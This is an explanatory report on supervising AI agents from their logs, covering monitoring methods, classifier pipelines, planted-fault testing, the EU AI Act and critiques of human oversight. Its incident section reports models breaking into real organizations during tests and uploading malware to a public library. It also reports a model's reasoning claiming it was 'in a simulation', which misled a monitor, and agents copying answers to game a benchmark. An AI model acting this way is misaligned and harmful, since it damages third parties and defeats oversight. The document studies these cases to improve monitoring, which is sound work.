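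The user's own words may not show whether they authorized an action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. It isn't clear that the request covered this. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, a mistake that a complete transcript doesn't prevent.

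Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a log can be evidence in a process of holding someone to account but can't replace that process. They examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, and noted which safeguards each one clearly described. Records of the agent's actions were clearly described in 37, points at which someone could stop the agent in six, independent checking of its work in four, ways to undo a mistake in two, and a way for people to challenge an action in one.

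The count covers only what the documents disclose, and companies may have safeguards that they don't publish. Researchers writing about a coding agent also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The actual gap is probably smaller than the one in the documents, but a passenger with a cancelled booking can rely only on safeguards they can find out about.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views of the same record, linked by a common identifier, because a full trace may expose private data and an auditor needs different details from a passenger. This approach is difficult when several companies each hold part of the record. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. Keeping every reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and the data would be spread across firms that don't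 share it. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common format that specifies what a trace should contain. The fields that show who authorized an action are short compared with the agent's reasoning, so a company that has to save money could keep them and discard much of the reasoning.

### Break-ins that went unnoticed for months

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The earliest of these tests took place in April, and the traces had contained evidence of the break-ins all along.

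Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had to break into fictional companies on a closed network and find hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment. The search began two days later and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had identified the three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

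At ten minutes per run, one person working full-time would have needed about 12 years to read all the traces. Searching them took about a day once Anthropic knew to look for signs of internet access. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that the search had missed, along with a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents as serious.

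The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem within three days through its general security monitoring, not by reading traces. Nothing was monitoring the test itself, but AISI's *Incident Report* says the general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then opened the agent's record, found that the agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm.

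Reviewers who found the right trace still had to work out what it meant. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, and 15 real systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this in its first report and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to bad behaviour by the models.

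Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the trace and changed the evidence it had received. Stronger evidence that the internet was real hardly affected the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor that the company tested on the trace.

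The trace alone gave reasons to doubt that the model really took the internet for a simulation. To open an account with the software library, the model tried to get a phone number, looked for money to pay for one, and finally found a free e-mail provider that the library had not blocked. A reader who began with those actions, before reading the model's explanations, would have been more likely to have those doubts.

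## Software that reads the logs first

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for break-ins only because software did nearly all the reading. A supervisor with far fewer records still needs a way to choose which ones a person will see, and each method misses different faults.

### Random sampling

The simplest method is to read a few records picked at random. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network engineers, who can't log every packet of data, may log one in 1,000. A random sample can turn up faults that nobody expected, because choosing it requires no idea of what a fault looks like. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how common faults are.

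Sampling works badly for rare faults. If 10 runs in a million are faulty, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing even one of them, and would need to read about 259,000 to have a 95% chance. Even after reading 300 runs without finding a fault, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of runs are faulty, which could still mean up to about 10,000 faulty runs in a million.

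Sampling whole traces rather than individual records keeps the steps of a task together. Someone who read one in 1,000 of Knight Capital's log records would almost never have seen a customer's order together with the trades it produced.

### Heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend watching agents more closely where a mistake would do more harm. An agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications needs more monitoring than one that summarizes meeting notes. They complain that companies now decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

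Suppose a company's staff can read 1,000 of a million runs, and 10,000 of those million runs involve payments. If the staff choose at random, each run has a 0.1% chance of being read. If they instead choose 900 payment runs and 100 others, each payment run has a 9% chance and every other run about 0.01%. The staff are then 90 times as likely to see a fault in a payment run, but only about a tenth as likely to see one in any other run.

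This tradeoff is worthwhile if the company has judged the stakes correctly. But a security test on a closed network looks harmless, and many companies would have monitored it only lightly before Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organizations during such tests. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that restricting what agents can do protects only against failures somebody predicted. Ranking tasks by risk has the same weakness, so a company should keep reading the logs from at least a few of the runs it considers safe.

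### A cheap check followed by an expensive one

Software can also read every record if most get only a check that uses little computing power. Anthropic does this with its "constitutional classifiers", programs that look for attempts to get dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons, out of its Claude models. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic reduced the computing power these programs need.

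The original version checked users' messages and Claude's answers separately, and added 23.7% to the computing required. Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation together. This more than halved the number of successful attempts in tests by human attackers, but needed 50% more computing. The company then added a lighter classifier in front, which passes on only the suspicious conversations. Finally, it replaced this lighter classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing, and the whole system now adds about 1%.

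*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind this account, reports that the final system needs over 40 times less computing than the classifier that reads both sides, and 8 times less than two stages without the probe. These figures imply that the extra computing rose from about 24% to 36%, then fell to 7% and finally to 1%.

An oversensitive first check does little harm here, because a false alarm leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. According to Anthropic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use, compared with 0.38% for the original.

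Two checks can reduce human reading in the same way. Imagine a million runs, of which 10 are faulty:

- The cheap check detects 95% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. It passes on 9.5 faulty runs on average and about 10,000 normal ones.
- The expensive check detects 90% of the faulty runs it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. It passes on 8.55 faulty runs and 100 normal ones.

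A person gets about 109 cases to review, and 8 or 9 of them, about one in 13, are real faults. After the simple check alone, the rate is about one in 1,050. Reading the cases takes about 18 hours at ten minutes each.

The two checks together catch 85.5% of the faults, fewer than either would catch alone, because a fault counts as caught only if both flag the run. The second check only examines runs that the first one flags, so it can't correct the first check's misses, however good it is.

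### When both checks make the same mistakes

As with combined alarms, the calculation assumes that the two checks' mistakes are unrelated. If the same harmless oddities set off both, the expensive check removes far fewer false alarms:

| Share of the cheap check's false alarms that the expensive check repeats | Cases for a person | Real faults among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | 1 in 13 |
| 10% | 1,009 | 1 in 118 |
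| 50% | 5,009 | 1 in 586 |
| 100% | 10,009 | 1 in 1,171 |

In every row, the expensive check could still have a false alarm rate of 1% over the whole million runs. A company that tested the checks separately would therefore miss the problem, so it has to test them together.

A company could instead have both checks read everything and act on an alarm from either one. A fault then escapes only if both checks miss it. If one check misses 5% of faults and the other misses 10%, only 0.5% escape when the misses are independent, but 5% escape if the second check misses everything that the first one misses.

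AI models tend to share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a cheap model called Jev, which returns only probabilities, with three language models that reason before they answer. Each model made 5,003 judgments, such as whether an essay or a chatbot's reply met a certain criterion. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the mistakes had been independent. Having Jev pass its uncertain cases to a language model saved a lot of money, but was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

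In this study, a judgment was "wrong" if it differed from the human raters' judgment. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from the raters' unwritten habits, such as generous marking. The items were not logs, so the errors could overlap more or less when models look for faults in logs.

Adding more models helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements shows how much independent evidence they provide:

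- 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges

With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. The two best models from one company may therefore be a poor pair of checkers.

Using checks that look at different evidence seems to help. Anthropic reports that its probe and text classifier detect different things. For an agent that shops online, one check could read the agent's account of its work and another could compare the cart with the order. The second check would have caught the item missing from the cart in Microsoft's pizza task.

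### Grouping similar records

Grouping similar records lets a person look through a few hundred groups instead of a million records. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, uses a language model to describe each conversation, then groups similar descriptions and titles each group. The user starts with broad categories, such as writing assistance, and opens narrower ones inside them.

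Groups of similar actions are most useful for finding faults when there is something to compare them with. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) splits agents' traces into single actions and places similar actions near each other on a map. It then highlights areas where one model has many more actions than the others, and a person clicks on a few points there to see what the model was doing.

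On a coding test called Commit0, log-reading software revealed that agents were copying the original program from the project's stored history instead of writing it themselves. Nobody had known this was possible. After the test's maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50% to 19%. The researchers also showed a language model a similar action from another test. It classified the action as routine until they gave it a report describing the problem.

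In three experiments, a reviewer who followed the highlighted areas found the first confirmed case of cheating after one to four actions on average, while a reviewer picking actions at random needed 6, 29 and 91. The highlighting saved reviewers real effort, but the cheating was common enough for random sampling to find it within an hour or two. In one of the experiments, the group of actions that revealed the problem contained 79 of the 4,006 actions. Two or three such actions in a million would probably not form a visible group.

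Comparison also fails if every group has the same fault. At Knight, a map of the router's eight servers would at first have shown one behaving differently from the other seven. After the technology team removed the new code from those seven, all eight would have looked alike.

### Results from mammograms and agent traces

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that machine reading can help people find rare cases. In Sweden's programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned women to this procedure or to one with AI support. The software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

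HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the size of the trial, 105,934 women, and the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. The detection figures are from a summary by the medical information service epocrates, and the last row follows from the others:

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
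| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. Radiologists also found more cancers without raising more false alarms. It is less clear how many women benefited, because the fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was small enough to be due to chance, and some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. However, the detection rate also rose for invasive cancers, which are more dangerous.

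The trial is better evidence for varying the amount of human reading than for removing it, because at least one radiologist looked at each examination, whereas a log filter usually leaves most records unread by people.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine tests and had a language model inspect 2,184 of the logs for shortcuts, mistakes and technical problems. In simulated flight bookings, agents had charged the wrong credit cards, and one had spent $2,010 for a customer with a budget of $1,000. On another test, agents had come across the answers online, though some did not use them.

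The model's reading of the logs also exposed a mistake in the research. A ready-made agent for the airline test contained examples from the test itself, so the researchers threw out results that had cost about $1,000 to produce. They think they would otherwise have published inflated scores.

People then checked 116 of the runs that the model had flagged, and agreed with it in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the test. They didn't measure how many faults it had missed, because it is much harder to confirm that a long trace contains no fault. The study therefore shows that the flags were reliable, but not that unflagged runs were free of faults. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent traces, includes 300 runs, normal ones among them, that two people labelled without seeing the machine's labels or each other's. This sample could help to measure missed faults.

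A model can also miss a fault because the trace lacks evidence of it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs don't necessarily contain enough evidence, and that logs in the same format can differ in meaning. If a trace doesn't record what an agent had permission to do, neither a person nor a model can tell from the trace whether the agent exceeded it.

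### Almost 38,000 possible flaws

Faster reading moves the delay to whoever has to confirm and repair what the software finds. The clearest figures concern source code instead of logs, but the order of work is the same. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude models to look for security flaws in widely used software. Some of it is open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found there, with these totals for November 2:

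| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer repairs. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity found only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers.

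The German news site KIberblick compared the two counts in *Glasswing* (2026). It reports that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, and that the 217 are the ones among them that the ledger marks as fixed. Maintainers have repaired about 12% of reported flaws by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's.

The two counts differ even more on recent progress. Between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while Anthropic's models found 11,813 more possible flaws. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard listed 421 repairs, so by that measure there were 208 new ones. At 208 every two months, maintainers would need about three and a half years to repair the reported flaws still open, even if Anthropic reported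 no more.

VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in a critical reading. Repairs also take time, and many of the reports were recent. Still, Anthropic describes the problem in similar terms. On its dashboard, the company calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed some flaws that it does not yet have the capacity to report. In May, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) quoted the company on the "relative ease of finding vulnerabilities compared with the difficulty of fixing them".

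In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who sign up. By then, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it had sent nearly 5,000 such reports to maintainers who had asked for them. This gets reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to check them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the service. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 to be genuine duplicates and one invalid. Results were much worse for the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data. VulnCheck says they had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine.

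These results can both be right, since the testers looked at 48 projects and only at findings rated high or critical, while curl is a single project. A program's maintainers may also be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity suspects that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings duplicated other Anthropic findings. Grouping the findings could have caught these duplicates before a maintainer saw them.

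A company that puts a filter in front of its logs can create the same backlog. If the two checks in the earlier example send reviewers 109 cases a day and the reviewers can handle 80, more than 10,000 cases will be waiting after a year. Hiring more reviewers may be hard. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that deciding whether a bank's agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against a client takes knowledge of the field, not just practice in sorting alarms.

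### Measuring misses with planted faults

A company can count its false alarms by checking every case the filter flags, but the missed faults are in records that nobody reads. In the example, one or two faulty runs remain among almost a million discarded ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 0.15% chance of finding a faulty one.

Planted faults get around this problem, because whoever planted them knows how many there are. Suppose that a company hides 50 faults in its records, and that its reviewers find 30 of them along with 6 real ones:

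- share of planted faults found: 30 ÷ 50 = 60%
- estimated number of real faults: 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10
- estimated number of real faults missed: 10 − 6 = 4

The estimate is right only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers find 60% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, there are about 20 real faults and reviewers have missed 14. Planted faults can easily be too obvious, like the fictional weapons that airports insert into X-ray images of nearly empty trays. A company can make them more realistic by copying faults from past incidents, including some that staff discovered only by accident.

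Chance also matters when the numbers are small. Even if reviewers find exactly 60% of real faults in the long run, it would not be surprising for them to find 6 when the logs contain anywhere from 6 to 17. The company can measure the 60% more precisely by planting more faults, but this uncertainty would remain because the number of real faults would stay the same.

If a company plants 50 faults to test how well it finds them, they should go into the raw records, before the filter reads them. If the filter passes on 40 and reviewers find 30 of those, the company knows that the filter and the reviewers each missed 10. Planting faults only among the flagged cases would test the reviewers but not the filter. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted faults, so that nobody repairs a system that isn't broken.

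### Who checks the filter?

A sceptic can object that using software to filter the records only moves the problem. People needed the filter because they couldn't read all the records, so they can't tell whether it chose the right ones. A program that checks the filter would also need checking, as would any program used to check that one.

People can check a filter without repeating its work by measuring how often it is wrong. The number of test cases this takes doesn't depend on how many records the system writes. With 50 planted faults, the margin of error on a detection rate of 60% is about 14 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. People have time to examine a few hundred cases carefully, so the chain of checkers can end with them. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI judges, using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find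 mistakes that several of them share.

The people who label the cases also make mistakes, but two of them can label the same cases separately and discuss any disagreements. The company also has to repeat the test after any update to the filter or the system it monitors, because a filter that caught 90% of the planted faults in March may do worse after the update.

The objection still holds for faults that are both rare and unforeseen. Nobody can plant a fault they haven't imagined, and a random sample will probably miss one that occurs in ten runs out of a million. In its July 2026 search, Anthropic overlooked a fourth break-in even though it knew what it was looking for.

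## Whether a person can supervise an automated decision system from its records

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to record what "high-risk" AI systems do and to appoint people who can tell when something goes wrong. This legal category includes AI that assesses whether someone is creditworthy.

### What the AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online guide to the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For other systems, somebody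 has to decide which events are relevant.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a safe stop. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

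As Baig and Kazmi explain in *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use a system, and requires them to keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that have reason to think using the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

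The six-month minimum for keeping records can be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic found a break-in that one of its models had committed in January, and a company that kept records only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then. A lender may need its records for even longer, because it may not learn for years whether it approved the right people.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as credit assessment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

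Systems that reach the market before these dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider sells one copy of its loan software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

Companies may also find it hard to show that they comply. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight, when they need a named reviewer with the authority to decide and a defined trigger for stepping in. Many also can't show that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is difficult even to define when oversight is "effective", or when a supervisor understands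 a system well enough.

### Four conditions for supervision

Rules like these can prevent harm only if four things are true:

1. The record contains evidence of the fault.
2. The supervisor can find that evidence in time.
3. The supervisor can recognize it as a sign of a fault.
4. The supervisor can act on it before the harm becomes serious.

Records usually contain evidence of the fault when software breaks down, but often lack it when software works as specified and makes bad decisions. To find out whether loan software treats an ethnic group unfairly, for example, the lender needs to know which applicants belong to that group. The Digital Omnibus doesn't require deployers to look for bias, but it now allows them to process such sensitive data for that purpose if this is strictly necessary and they meet strict conditions.

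Nobody can read all the records, so supervisors depend on software to find evidence in time. Software searches quickly when people know what to look for, but Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations months before anyone thought to search the traces.

Recognizing a fault is even harder, because a record's meaning depends on its context and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Participants who read agents' traces accepted about half of the wrong answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another study, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects with no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

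A supervisor needs both authority and preparation to act on a fault. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who leaves other work to respond to an alarm has no such preparation. Practical skills also fade without use, but taking over from a failing system requires more skill than usual.

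A supervisor stops a fault only if all four conditions hold, so the success rates multiply:

| Step | Share that succeeds | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The record contains evidence | 93% | Failures of distributed systems that show up in logs |
| Software passes the case to a person | 85.5% | The imaginary pair of checks, one cheap and one expensive |
| The person recognizes the fault | 70% | Laboratory searches for rare targets |
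| The person acts in time | 90% | Assumption |

The result is 0.93 × 0.855 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 50%. The figures come from very different settings, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how little better logging can achieve by itself. Perfect logs would raise the result only to 54%, while perfect recognition would raise it to 72%.

Stopping half of the faults is a benefit if the company would run the system anyway, but it is much less reassuring if the company or a regulator accepts a dangerous system only because someone is supervising it.

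### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge called the supervisor's task impossible. A company lets a computer decide because it is faster and weighs more factors than people do, so a supervisor can't check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether its results seem acceptable. But a company that considered human judgement inadequate for making the decisions has no good reason to rely on it to evaluate them.

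The conclusion doesn't follow when a decision is easier to check than to make. Planning the best route for 100 deliveries is difficult, but anyone can see when a route leaves out a customer. Knight Capital needed a computer to split orders and send them to exchanges in fractions of a second, but comparing the number of shares ordered with the number traded takes only subtraction. People can also be poor at judging one question, such as who will repay a loan, and good at judging another, such as whether the reason for refusing the nurse was legitimate.

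The argument is much stronger for predictions that nobody can check by looking at them. Suppose that loan software correctly predicts whether 80% of applicants will repay, a reviewer correctly predicts 70%, and they disagree about 30%. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Because their accuracy differs by ten points, the 30% must consist of 20% whom the software gets right and 10% whom the reviewer gets right. The software is therefore right in two disagreements out of three, and a reviewer who always overrode it would lower accuracy from 80% to 70%. Overriding helps only if the reviewer can tell which disagreements are the software's mistakes, for example by using information that the software never received.

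Whether it is enough to judge results therefore depends on the system:

| System | What a person can judge from its results | Time before serious harm | Is that enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-order router | Whether it traded more than customers ordered | Seconds or minutes | Only if software makes the comparison and stops the router |
| Loan software, one refusal | Whether the reason is legitimate | Days or weeks | Yes for bad reasons, no for wrong predictions |
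| Loan software, all refusals | Whether approval rates differ between groups | Months | Yes for finding a gap, but not for explaining it |
| Coding agent | Whether its code passes good tests | Until the code is released | Partly, because tests cover only the cases someone thought of |
| Agent that makes payments | Whether a payment matches the request | None, if the payment is final | Only if someone checks before the payment |

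A company can make supervision easier by choosing a simpler system. Bainbridge argued that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, a supervisor who disagrees with a decision can't trace its steps to find where the disagreement begins. A lender could replace a complicated model with a short table of points for income, debts and payment history. The table would probably predict repayment less well, but a loan officer could recalculate the score behind any refusal in a minute.

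Some systems fail too fast for a person to supervise them from their records. Bainbridge thought failures that develop within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 40 such policies and concludes that people can't carry out the oversight the policies require. The policies then do harm by making faulty and controversial algorithms look safe enough to use. Agencies and vendors can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm or giving it up.

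If a benefits agency's software wrongly rejects 500 of 10,000 claims and reviewers catch 30% of these mistakes, 150 people get their benefits after all and 350 don't. A human has then confirmed each of those 350 rejections, which may make them harder to challenge.

Whether the review requirement did more good than harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the agency would have used the software anyway, the requirement helped 150 people. If politicians approved the software only because they expected reviewers to catch its mistakes, the requirement contributed to the 350 wrongful rejections. The earlier error rate also matters, because if caseworkers used to reject 800 valid claims, claimants as a group are better off with the software, even with poor review.

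It is hard to find out how often an oversight requirement leads an agency to adopt an algorithm, so this part of Green's case is difficult to prove. Green's remedy, which doesn't depend on it, would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve these justifications before the agency could go ahead.

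The demand for evidence is the more useful half of this proposal because it would also work for a private lender, which has no voters to consult. The AI Act requires less. Article 14 describes what supervisors must be able to do but sets no minimum share of faults they must catch. A regulator could ask an agency for the results of a test with planted faults. If the agency's reviewers caught 30% of them, it would have trouble presenting review as a safeguard.

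### Supervision that wears down the supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that present oversight of AI agents doesn't work but think that companies can redesign it. Their main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves, and beginners may never learn how. Supervisors also lose track of what is going on, because they have become onlookers. When the agent does something unusual, they are poorly prepared to notice it or take over.

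Training may also make faults harder for reviewers to find. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions. Suppose an agent can describe the same faulty plan in two ways, one that lists the uncertainties and one that is short and confident. If tired reviewers approve the confident version more often, and the developer treats approval as a sign of quality, training will favour confident descriptions. Reviewers will then see fewer of the uncertainties that might have made them look more closely.

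It is plausible that supervisors lose some of their ability over time, but the evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research about older kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and studies of other uses of AI. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model, which is weak evidence about people who check an agent's payments. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most work on human oversight is theoretical or uses experiments with artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Measuring how much ability supervisors lose, and how quickly, would require following them for months or years.

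Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to supervising agents as they did to using search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and following a plan with many steps as it unfolds is harder than judging a web page. They accept that better explanations and displays would help, but note that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, or may trust the agent more just because it gave one.

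Many of their proposals change the reviewer's working conditions instead of the display:

- Reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it can't influence them.
- They review related actions together instead of one click at a time.
- The company plants known errors in the agent's output. A reviewer who misses one gets a break, a different task or more training.
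- Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- People who benefit from an approval don't give it, and nobody has a target for the number of approvals.

Research on other kinds of work supports several of these measures, but Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them together on people who supervise agents. The measures also have drawbacks. Tracking how long reviewers spend on each case is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could misuse the data to judge their productivity. Writing down every decision first would take too long, so a company would have to reserve it for the most serious cases.

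Planting errors can also reduce trust in the system. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often just to keep them alert. A company can reduce this problem by planting errors only in the cases it sends for review and telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted.

Mitchell and colleagues are more hopeful than Green about what reviewers can learn to do. A company can test which view holds for its own reviewers by introducing the changes for half of them and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

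### Oversight saturation

Even a rested, well-trained reviewer can be overloaded when agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. Reviewers begin to trust output they have no time to check, then approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills needed to check it.

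Suppose a careful review takes three minutes and each agent makes 40 requests a day. One person can review 160 requests in an eight-hour day, which is enough for four agents. If the company runs ten agents, 400 requests arrive each day. A reviewer who still spends three minutes on each will fall behind by 240 a day, and everyone will see the backlog. If the reviewer speeds up to 72 seconds per request, the queue will be empty every evening. A manager who looks only at the queue will then think the reviewer is coping, although each request gets less than half the time it needs.

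Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can go unnoticed in this way long before any failure gets through. Saturation can also grow faster than the number of agents if the agents work together. Four agents form six pairs and ten form 45, so a reviewer tracking what they pass to one another may have over seven times as many connections to watch.

To prevent saturation, Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. They also suggest tracking the queue alongside measures such as the time spent per request, how often reviewers override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. When the load gets too high, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

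*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly recommends limiting submissions in fields such as scientific publishing, where anyone can submit material and AI makes it easier to produce more. Once submissions persistently exceed what reviewers can handle, review becomes a formality. Limiting volume should be easier for a company that supervises its own agents than for a journal, because the company decides how many to run. But a company that goes back from ten agents to four loses 60% of their output, so it may prefer to believe that its reviewer is keeping up.

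Choosing a different system can reduce the load without this loss, even when the two systems are almost equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. At 500 tasks a day, that is 196 reviews for the first system and 148 for the second, and only the second is within the 160 that one person can do carefully. The second system presumably needed fewer reviews because its doubtful answers stood out more clearly.

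### Watching systems or limiting them

Because attention is scarce, Srikumar and Nguyen propose concentrating it where a mistake would do the most harm. They see this as urgent because agents increasingly act instead of just giving information. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that can take actions such as editing files, running code or making payments rose from 27% to 65%. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone stopped it. A company can monitor its riskiest agents more closely without waiting for a new law or industry standard.

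The AI Act already takes a similar approach. It reserves these duties for high-risk systems and requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and setting. But closer monitoring still relies on someone noticing the fault.

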